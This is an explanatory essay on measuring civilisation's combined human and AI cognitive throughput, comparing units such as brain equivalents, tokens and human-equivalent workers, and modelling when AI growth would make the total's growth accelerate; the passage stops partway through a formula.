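# Is civilisation's total cognitive throughput rising, and is its growth accelerating?

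## What is cognitive throughput, and what would acceleration mean?

Cognitive throughput is the amount of mental work that people and machines do in a given time. Until recently people did nearly all of it, so the total depended mainly on how many people there were and how much of their time they spent on it. AI systems have added a second source, which is growing much faster than the population. People often confuse the question of whether civilisation's total is rising with the harder question of whether its growth is speeding up.

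Much of the new machine work comes from language models, which read and write text as tokens, each a word or piece of a word. Inference means running a trained model to do work, as opposed to training it. An AI agent is a system in which a model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step.

The idea that machines could speed up thinking goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people could, and those machines could design still better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Whether growth accelerates depends on how much each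 round of design adds, which the argument doesn't quantify.

Economists came to the question late and asked a narrower version of it, whether the economy's growth rate will rise. Aghion, Jones and Jones asked how to reconcile the arrival of AI with growth rates that have long stayed roughly constant. William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching "economic singularity", and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows such indicators monthly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add human and AI cognitive labour together and expect the total's growth rate to jump once AI's contribution rivals that of humans. If they are right, new technologies and hard decisions would arrive faster than people could deliberate and institutions could respond.

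### Capacity, throughput and output

Suppose a laboratory has 100 computers, each able to run an AI system that reads 50 scientific papers an hour. The machines' cognitive capacity is 5,000 papers an hour. On a typical day the staff switch on only 20 of them, so their cognitive throughput is 1,000 papers an hour. The laboratory's cognitive output after a month is two findings worth publishing. The scientists have a capacity and a throughput too, and one who spends the afternoon waiting for a delivery leaves capacity unused.

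Each quantity can change without the others changing. If the laboratory buys another 100 computers but doesn't use them, capacity doubles while throughput and output stay the same. If the staff instead switch on the 80 idle machines, throughput rises fivefold, but output may not change, because the extra machines may reread the same papers or the findings may depend on a slow experiment. One good idea from a postdoc could double output without the laboratory reading any more papers.

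Published figures do not always distinguish throughput from capacity. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates how much AI computation a civilisation could support by multiplying its total power, the fraction of that power it devotes to cognition, and the number of operations its computers perform per joule of energy. Sharma calls the product "available cognitive throughput", but it measures capacity. For 2024, Sharma starts with the average power used by the world's data centres, about 47 billion watts, subtracts an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and assumes that 5 to 30 per cent of the rest went to AI-type work. This gives roughly 2 to 11 thousand billion billion operations per second. Sharma warns against treating such figures, which are upper limits on what the hardware could do, as the amount of thinking actually done.

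Capacity can grow far more than output. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones points out that people using a desktop computer today have about 100 million times as many transistors as their counterparts had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. He attributes the shortfall to "weak links", the parts of a job that do not get faster when the computing does.

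A simple identity ties the quantities together:

output = capacity × share of capacity in use × results per unit of work

Throughput is capacity multiplied by the share of it in use. Evidence about either factor is evidence about throughput only if the other stays constant, which it seldom does.

### Level, growth rate and acceleration

The level of a quantity is its size at a given moment. Its growth rate is the proportional change per year, so a rise from 100 to 110 in one year is growth of 10 per cent. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. The table shows four quantities that all start at 100 and grow by 10 per cent in the first year.

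| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth rate in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additions | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 10%, 9.1%, 8.3%, 7.7% |
| Constant growth rate | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 146.4 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| One step up | 100 | 110 | 121 | 145.2 | 174.2 | 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% |
| Continuing rise | 100 | 110 | 126.5 | 151.8 | 189.8 | 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% |

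The quantity with a constant growth rate causes the most confusion. It grows by 10 in the first year, then 11, then 12.1, then 13.3, so its line on an ordinary graph curves upwards, but its growth rate never changes. This is exponential growth, not acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attributes part of the confusion to two senses of "growth rate". In the usual, relative sense, going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. In the rarer, absolute sense, it is the same as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth speeds up only in the absolute sense.

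Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad notes that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. According to Jones, US economic growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. At that rate, a quantity grows almost twentyfold over the period without any acceleration.

Logarithms make the difference visible. Write X for the quantity, t for time and ln for the natural logarithm. Then

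growth rate: g = d(ln X)/dt = (dX/dt)/X

acceleration: dg/dt = d²(ln X)/dt²

The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm, and acceleration is the change in that slope. In the series with constant growth, the natural logarithms of 100, 110 and 121 are 4.605, 4.700 and 4.796, which rise by about 0.095 each year. The slope is 0.095 rather than 0.10 because it measures growth continuously instead of once a year. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, constant growth is therefore a straight line, however steep, and acceleration is an upward bend.

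Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the growth rate of the laboratory's output equals the growth rate of capacity, plus that of the share in use, plus that of the results per unit of work. If the laboratory takes two years to go from using 20 of its 100 computers to using all of them, at a constant growth rate, its throughput grows by about 124 per cent a year and then stops growing, because the share in use cannot pass 100 per cent. An observer who looked only at the start of that period would have reported a sharp acceleration, even though the laboratory had bought no computers.

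### A step up or a continuing rise

A growth rate that has risen may settle at its new value or keep climbing, and over a few decades the two paths lead to very different outcomes. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) includes both among the ways AI could alter economic growth, along with the possibility that AI lowers it. Its example of a one-time rise is the Industrial Revolution, which took the world's growth rate from near zero to over 2 per cent a year.

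The survey uses two terms from Aghion and colleagues for a growth rate that keeps climbing. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a "Type II growth explosion", output reaches infinity at a finite date. The later edition of the survey, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), uses robots that build robots to illustrate a climbing growth rate. If each robot's productivity stays fixed, their number grows at a constant rate. If the robots also get better at building, they might double their number in the first year, triple it in the second and quadruple it in the third, so that one robot becomes 2, then 6, then 24.

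Good's loop is compatible with all of these paths. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how Aghion and colleagues reduced it to a single relation, in which a machine's capability grows at a pace that depends on the capability already in place. One way to write it is

dX/dt = a·X^φ

where a is a positive constant and φ (phi) governs the returns. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to win than the last, and the growth rate decays towards zero even though machines go on designing better machines. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and the rate constant. Only if φ is above 1 does the growth rate rise, and then X heads for infinity in finite time. With φ equal to 2 and growth of 10 per cent a year at the outset, X doubles after five years, doubles again after another two and a half, again after one and a quarter, and has no finite value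 at year ten. So Good's premise, that machines can improve machines, does not by itself deliver the explosion. It needs an assumption about returns as well.

Nothing physical reaches infinity, as Trammell and Korinek grant, but growth could follow such a path until land, energy or some other limit stops it. World population growth accelerated in a similar way, but the acceleration did not last. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad describes a famous 1960 model that extended the accelerating trend to an infinite population in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off near 11 billion by 2100.

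Only later measurements can distinguish a single step up from a continuing rise. One measurement gives a level, two give a growth rate, and three are needed to show a change in the growth rate. In the table, the "one step up" and "continuing rise" quantities both grow by 20 per cent in the third year. They differ in the fourth, but that is enough to tell them apart only because the numbers are exact. With noisy data, an observer would need a much longer run, and someone who extrapolated from the moment of the jump could end up far too high or far too low.

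### Why the scale needs a true zero

Percentage changes make sense only on a scale with a true zero, a value that means "none of it". If a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles. In Fahrenheit the same warming is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36 per cent. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the increase is about 3.5 per cent, and only this figure describes a proportional change in temperature. In the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, Celsius is an "interval" scale, where only differences are meaningful, and Kelvin is a "ratio" scale, where percentage changes are meaningful too.

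Most measures of AI ability lack a true zero. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a capabilities index. It set the scale by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points, and it says the absolute values are meaningless. A move from 130 to 150 looks like growth of 15 per cent. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the growth between the same two models would look like 67 per cent.

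Epoch AI intends equal gaps on the index to represent equally impressive gains. If they do, a steeper line means faster progress in points per year, but the percentage growth rate is still undefined. The gaps also depend on the statistical model that converts test scores into points, so a different model could widen some and narrow others.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. On that conversion, the 20 points between the two models amount to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. Minutes have a true zero, so we can say that the length of task has grown exponentially. We can't conclude the same about intelligence, because a model that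 can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

Sceptics face the same problem. Thorstad observes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a fair objection to inferring intelligence directly from hardware. But Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, citing work by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains on measures such as chess and Go ratings. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because an Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, has no true zero, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds, and we can't tell from the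 data which of the two is the true measure of chess ability.

Counts of work avoid this problem because hours, tokens, chips and watts all have a true zero. Their growth rates are therefore meaningful, and a series of those rates can show whether growth is accelerating. But counts can't establish whether a token from this year's model represents as much thinking as one from last year's, or how many tokens match an hour of a person's work.

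## How can human and machine thinking be counted together?

To add a day of human thinking to a day of machine thinking, we need an exchange rate between them. Whatever the unit, the sum takes the same form:

total = human hours + machine work ÷ (machine work that matches one human hour)

Labour surveys and company reports give rough figures for the first two quantities. Nobody can observe the third directly, and estimates of it differ a hundredfold or more. Researchers have tried computer operations, tokens or words, the time a person would need for the same task, and weights based on skills or wages.

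### Operations per second and brain equivalents

Engineers usually state the speed of an AI chip in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. If the brain's work also amounts to some number of operations per second, dividing the machines' total by that number gives a count of "brain equivalents". Sharma takes a civilisation's capacity for AI computation (C), which is its power (P) times the share devoted to cognition (f) times the operations per joule (η, eta), and divides it by the brain's own rate (C_brain):

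C = f × P × η

N = C ÷ C_brain

Sharma sets computing efficiency (η) at 10¹² FLOP/s per watt and the human brain's computing rate (C_brain) at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Humanity used about 2 × 10¹³ watts in 2024. Devoting all of that power to AI would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, equivalent to two billion brains, or about one for every four people.

Only a sliver of that power goes to AI. Sharma converts the estimate for 2024, 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, to between 10⁵ and 10⁷ brain equivalents, using published estimates of C_brain from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one does not:

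lowest: 1.8 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 18,000

highest: 1.1 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁵ = 11 million

The range should therefore start at about 18,000, less than a fifth of the printed figure. Its two ends differ by a factor of about 600, with a factor of 100 coming from uncertainty about the brain and a factor of 6 from uncertainty about how much of the computing was AI. Even the highest figure equals about a seventh of 1 per cent of the world's 8.1 billion human brains.

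Estimates of the brain's computing rate differ partly because they count different things as an operation, so better instruments alone won't settle the disagreement. Some estimates include only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Others add the processing inside a neuron's branches, or slower chemical changes, and are far higher. When discussing the sources of error, Sharma extends the upper end to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would lower the minimum to 1,800 brain equivalents.

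Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed. One estimates the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, but stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus. His range puts Sharma's total for 2024 anywhere between 18,000 and 1.1 billion brain equivalents.

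Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. An exchange rate also requires an estimate of how much thinking today's software does with each operation, which he did not attempt. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* is more sceptical, and suggests that giving a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s may mismeasure it.

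Even among machines, the amount of work in an operation varies. Sharma lists the Nvidia B200 chip at about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule when it trains models with 16-bit numbers, and about 4 × 10¹³ when it runs them with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit arithmetic is less precise, so ten times as many operations need not mean ten times as much thinking. Carlsmith also points out that a processor sits idle if memory cannot supply data fast enough.

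The larger fault of counting operations per second is that it ignores software. A data centre has the same number of brain equivalents whether it runs the best model available, a useless one or none at all. The measure suits questions about capacity, such as how much AI a given supply of electricity could support.

### Tokens and words

Tokens come closer to throughput, because a model generates them only when it is working. The AI analyst Alan D. Thompson (2026) compares the output of all AI models with everything that people say and write. He assumes about 13,000 spoken and 3,000 written words per person per day, and 1.33 tokens per word:

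16,000 × 1.33 × 8.3 billion people ≈ 176 trillion tokens a day

In February 2026 Thompson projected that AI output would pass this figure by June. His comparison leaves out human thought but includes the long chains of reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. By his account, this reasoning multiplies the number of tokens per query by 10 to 40.

Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If everyone in the world did this, humanity's daily total would be about 2,000 trillion tokens, 11 times Thompson's figure. The assumed speed is uncertain. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for AI development, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 600 words a minute. That would raise the human total by more than half. Much thinking also doesn't take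 place in words, such as recognising a face or judging whether a sofa will fit through a door.

Published token counts also mix reading with writing. Google reported in May 2026 that it was handling 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day. That total is equivalent to 61 per cent of everything humanity says and writes in a day, but it appears to include text that Google's models read as well as text they generate. If the models read three tokens for each one they write, as Thompson assumes where companies give only a total, they generated about 27 trillion a day, or 15 per cent of the human total.

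Agents read far more than that. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, quotes results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In each eight-hour run, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000, or 58 tokens read for each one written.

Much of this reading is repetition. An agent typically rereads its instructions and earlier steps each time it acts, and the system stores that text in a cache to avoid processing it from scratch. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens there, against 1.4 trillion for people, but more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens were cached prompts. Without those, the agents' total falls below 1.1 trillion, less than the people's total, which still includes any cached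 prompts.

Even with cached text left out, a token doesn't always represent the same amount of thinking. Lee, in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied as much as thirtyfold. In experiments with Llama 3.1 70B that Lee also describes, an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times the energy of an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67 to 82 per cent. If thinking were measured by energy, the less accurate method would count as more than twice as much thinking. Lee recommends measuring the cost of each successfully completed task.

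### Human-equivalent workers

A completed task offers a more direct exchange rate, because people and machines can both attempt it. If an AI system does a job that takes a person an hour, it has done an hour's worth of human work, however many tokens it used. The number of human-equivalent workers is then

workers = AI tokens per day ÷ tokens the AI needs for one person's working day

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI, whose main model was then GPT-5, and estimated the company's daily tokens in two ways. The first used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's inference hardware had the computing capacity of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speeds such chips reach in practice, this hardware could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that gave somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second multiplied about 4 billion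 daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model, which gave 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then estimated in two ways how many tokens make up a person's working day. The first estimate, based on human thinking speed, was 240,000 tokens. The second used METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. The table compares these results with a calculation from brain equivalents, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

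| Method | One person's day | OpenAI's total in workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 79 million |
| Task time, fewest tokens | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Task time, most tokens | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Brain computing power | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | 116,000 |

The result from thinking speed is between 3 and 33 times the results from task time, which means that GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens on METR's tasks to do the work of one token of human thought. On other tasks, GPT-5 may need fewer tokens than a person. Epoch AI notes that it translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, so no single ratio applies to every kind of work.

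Epoch AI combined the token-based methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range. Epoch AI says the brain method's result is around 500 times smaller than its own, but that result is 116,000 workers, which is about 60 times smaller. Part of that 60-fold gap arises because the brain method assumes a brain that works round the clock. With an eight-hour day, the method gives about 350,000 workers, and the ratio falls to 20.

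The estimate measures throughput because it starts from tokens OpenAI's models actually generated, although Epoch AI presents it as the number of workers OpenAI's hardware could support. It applies only to tasks that AI can do. Seven million human-equivalent workers could not have replaced 7 million people, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do, however many tokens it used. The METR tasks also all involve software, one of the fields in which AI systems are strongest.

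caseymilkweed reached a similar exchange rate by way of cost. In METR's study, about $80 of AI use at market prices matched 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 an hour, roughly half the cost of renting an H100 for an hour. An H100 could therefore do two hours of expert work every hour. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which caseymilkweed converts to 8 million workers, or about 1 per cent of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. But chips don't go home after eight hours. Eight million hours of work every hour, day and night, fill 24 million eight-hour days, or 2.4 per cent of that workforce. On this basis each chip matches six workers, against nearly 15 in Epoch AI's median estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on METR's tasks.

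A year later, Epoch AI estimated how many agents the coming supply of chips could run. Li and Bye (2026) explain in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the supply of a special kind of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so the researchers estimated chip production using projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so Li and Bye equate the total with the working hours of about 140 to 700 million people. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

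This figure and the earlier estimate of 7 million both count "workers", but we cannot divide one by the other to get a growth rate. The estimate of 7 million covers a single company and adjusts for how much work GPT-5 did with its tokens. This one covers the whole industry's chips and counts only the hours agents could run, though an agent may do far more or far less in an hour than a person does. It also measures capacity rather than use, since chips may sit idle for lack of data centres or customers. When estimating revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the computing serves paying customers, and applying that share here would cut the hours to those of 28 to 140 million people.

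The count also depends on which model the chips run. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many, if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run. That would mean more hours of work, but we can't tell from the number of agents whether it would mean more thinking.

### People weighted by skill or wage

A count of hours treats an hour of a surgeon's thinking and an hour of a cashier's as equal. Economists often correct for this by weighting each hour by its wage. If the average wage is $30, an hour paid at $60 counts as two hours, and an hour paid at $15 counts as half an hour. Wage data are easy to find, but wages reflect scarcity and bargaining power as well as skill.

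Prices are a poor measure of machine thinking. In the RE-Bench tasks, an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while the human experts received an average of about $1,855. If an agent's run was as good as an expert's work, it would add $1,855 worth of thinking to the total at the human wage, but only about a fifteenth as much at its own price. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the value of a fixed amount of AI work, measured at its current price, would fall to about a thirteenth in a year.

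Weights based on skill avoid market prices. Demographers began with headcounts, moved on to people of working age, and later weighted populations by education and health. Existing estimates of this kind cover 185 countries, but they leave out the tools that people think with. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, adds them through a measure called the Effective Cognitive Population:

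ECP = N × H × (1 + AC)

N is a country's population. H is its human capital, which Shin derives from S, the country's score on a World Bank index of health, education and employment:

H = exp((S − 325) ÷ 100)

A score of 325 represents full potential and gives an H of 1, while a score of 225 gives 0.37. A is AI opportunity, the average of a country's scores for digital infrastructure and for innovation and economic integration. C is "conversion governance", the country's score for regulation and ethics. A and C are both based on scores from the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness and run from 0 to 1.

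A country of 50 million people might have an S of 225, an A of 0.6 and a C of 0.7. Adjusting for human capital reduces the 50 million to 18.4 million, and multiplying by the AI term, 1.42, raises this to 26.1 million. If C were 0.2, the AI term would be 1.12 and the total 20.6 million. Because A and C are multiplied together, good infrastructure adds little to the total in a country with weak rules.

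Shin tested how well the measure accounted for differences in total economic output among 144 countries in 2024. Population alone accounted for 62.3 per cent of the variation, population weighted by human capital for 84.9 per cent, and the full measure for 88.2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from human capital. The gain from AI is hard to interpret because AI preparedness rises with national income, so a high score may simply reflect that a country was already rich.

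The data do not support the idea that opportunity and governance reinforce each other. Shin tested for this effect, holding constant each country's physical capital, human capital and population, as well as A and C themselves. The estimate was negative, and if there were no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 37 per cent of the time (p = 0.371). Adding the interaction also made predictions slightly worse for countries left out of the calculation. Shin keeps the multiplication as a rule for planners, not as a finding about how economies work.

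Effective Cognitive Population measures the conditions for thinking and does not count hours of thought or tokens generated. H is the productivity that a child born today could expect to reach under current conditions. A and C describe how ready a country is for AI. If its people used ten times as much AI next year, with the same infrastructure and rules, its Effective Cognitive Population would not change. Since A and C cannot exceed 1, AI can at most double the count, however much work it does.

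### Choosing a unit

The best unit depends on the question.

| Question | Most suitable unit | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the hardware do? | Operations per second, or agents it could run at once | Ignores how good the software is and how much of the hardware is in use |
| How much are models working now? | Generated tokens | Tokens per task vary with the model and the method |
| How much human work does that match? | Human-equivalent workers, by task time | Covers only tasks that AI can do |
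| What is the work worth? | Hours weighted by wage or price | Falling prices shrink the same work |
| How ready is a country to use its people's skills and AI? | Effective Cognitive Population | Contains no measure of work done |

For growth and acceleration, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes over time. Write M for the machine work, in tokens or operations, and k for the amount of it that matches one human hour. The machines' contribution is M ÷ k, and its growth rate, measured as the slope of the logarithm, is

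growth of contribution = growth of M − growth of k

If we choose a k that is ten times too high, the contribution comes out ten times too low in every year, but its growth rate is still correct. The hundredfold uncertainty about the brain leads to the same kind of error, provided that we use the same figure throughout, and so does a wrong assumption about the speed of human thinking.

A k that drifts is more harmful. If models generate twice as many tokens this year but also need twice as many for each task, the token count doubles while the work stays the same. If k drifts at a steady rate, the measured growth rate is wrong by the same amount every year, so changes in the growth rate are still measured correctly. If the drift speeds up or slows down, it can create a false acceleration or hide a real one. Models that reason at length before answering caused a sudden change of this kind in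 tokens per query.

Estimates of hardware growth also depend on the measure used. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the measure of agent capacity depends on memory and fast connections as well as arithmetic, because it estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each comes with 262,000 tokens of stored text. In a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the predicted rate. The 4.6-fold estimate holds if other chips fall short by the same proportion, but it is too high if older chips come closer to their predicted rates.

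Once we add human work to the total, even a constant error in k changes the growth rate, because the weight given to fast-growing AI work depends on k. Suppose that a billion knowledge workers increase by 1 per cent a year and that AI work doubles every year. If AI starts out equal to 7 million workers, Epoch AI's median for OpenAI, the total grows by 1.7 per cent in the first year. At the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, 400,000 workers, it grows by just over 1 per cent, and at the top, 300 million, by nearly 24 per cent. The calculation also assumes that an hour of AI work can replace an hour of human work.

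## When does AI growth speed up the total?

When a small, fast-growing quantity is added to a large, slow-growing one, the sum at first grows at close to the slow rate. As the fast-growing part becomes a larger share of the sum, the sum's growth rate rises, even if that part's own growth rate stays constant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse base much of their argument on this effect. The effect applies only if AI can do thinking that people would otherwise have to do, and economists disagree about how far that is true.

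### The argument from growth rates

MacAskill and Moorhouse look at research, the thinking that goes into science and technology. They measure AI's contribution by the number of remote human researchers it would take to match it.

Human research effort grows slowly, at about 4 per cent a year. One estimate for AI multiplies two trends. The first is the cost of running a model of a given ability, which falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a faster model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. The second is the computing power available for inference, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

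The 25-fold figure is cautious in one way, because it assumes that all progress goes into running more copies rather than smarter ones. If MacAskill and Moorhouse had counted the gains that developers make after the main training, such as better tools and prompts, the figure would have been 75-fold. But the 25-fold figure measures capacity, not throughput. Prices also fall when sellers accept thinner margins, which doesn't reduce the computing that models need.

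They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 600 times faster than human effort, dividing 2,400 per cent a year by 4 per cent. Measured by the slope of the logarithm, the rates are 322 and 3.9 per cent, a ratio of 82, and their conclusion still holds. Even if AI's yearly growth fell a hundredfold, to 24 per cent, it would be six times the human rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers and about 10 million human ones. If the AI trend of 25-fold growth a year continued, the total would grow by 28 per cent in the first year, and the AI researchers would catch up with the humans after about 17 months. In the year after that, the total would grow 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades, and they consider growth of 5-fold to 25-fold a year for the decade after that.

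### Why the total accelerates

Write H for human work, A for AI work in human equivalents, and gH and gA for their growth rates, measured as slopes of the logarithm. If the two kinds of work simply add, then

total = H + A

g = s·gA + (1 − s)·gH

where g is the growth rate of the total and s is AI's share of it. The share changes at a speed of

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(gA − gH)

If gA and gH stay constant, g changes only because s does:

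dg/dt = (gA − gH) × ds/dt = s(1 − s)(gA − gH)²

If human and AI throughput each grow at a constant rate, the total's growth rate still rises whenever those two rates differ, because the rise is proportional to the square of the difference. The effect is strongest when AI does half the work and weak when it does very little or nearly all of it.

An illustration can start with a billion knowledge workers, growing by 2 per cent a year, and AI work equivalent to 7 million people, growing 4.6-fold a year. The combination is only illustrative, because the 7 million is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, while the 4.6 is Li's figure for the industry's capacity to run agents. Measured as slopes of the natural logarithm, the two growth rates are 2 and 153 per cent a year, and the total grows at 3 per cent a year at the start, 7 per cent after one year, 21 per cent after two and 61 per cent after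 three. The total's growth rate rises fastest, by 57 percentage points a year, shortly after the third year, when AI work equals human work.

After six years the total grows at 150 per cent, almost AI's own rate, and the acceleration is nearly over. Simply adding AI to the human total therefore produces one large rise in the growth rate. For the rate to keep climbing, AI's own growth would have to speed up, for instance because AI systems improve their own software. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that this feedback loop would make AI progress accelerate. The acceleration of the total also becomes more vulnerable to a slowdown in AI's growth. By the sixth year, a fall of just 4 percentage points a year in AI's growth rate would cancel it.

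### When the two kinds of work limit each other

A count of hours spent thinking rises with every hour added, even if nobody needed the work. A total meant to measure what thinking achieves has to account for bottlenecks. For example, a law firm with ten times as many draft contracts but the same number of negotiators will not close ten times as many deals.

Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

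total = (b·H^ρ + (1 − b)·A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here b is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho), the substitution parameter, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 1, the two inputs add. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes H^b × A^(1−b). If ρ is below 0, each input limits the total, and no amount of AI can make up for a shortage of people. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1 when ρ is 0.

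The growth rate of the total is still s·gA + (1 − s)·gH, but s now means the percentage by which the total rises when AI work rises by 1 per cent. That share changes ρ times as fast as before, and so does the growth rate:

dg/dt = ρ·s(1 − s)(gA − gH)²

Whether growth speeds up or slows down therefore depends on the sign of ρ. If ρ is positive, AI, the fast-growing input, gains weight and the total's growth accelerates. If ρ is zero, the total grows at a steady rate. If ρ is negative, each extra unit of AI matters less than the one before, and growth slows towards the human rate. The table repeats the earlier example with four values of ρ and the same starting share.

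| Years elapsed | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 21% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 61% | 11% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 150% | 61% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

In every column, AI work grows 97-fold in the first three years. With ρ at −1, that growth raises the total by only 0.7 per cent, and unlimited AI work would raise it hardly any further. With ρ at 0.5, the total reaches the same growth rates as under simple addition but takes twice as long.

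### The weak-link argument

Charles Jones is the best-known advocate of a negative ρ, though he applies it to tasks and not directly to people and machines. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 even though its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's argument that growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else holds production back. Jones gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

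Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model of the whole economy. Within any one task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, the elasticity is 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of −2.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share c of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

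(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

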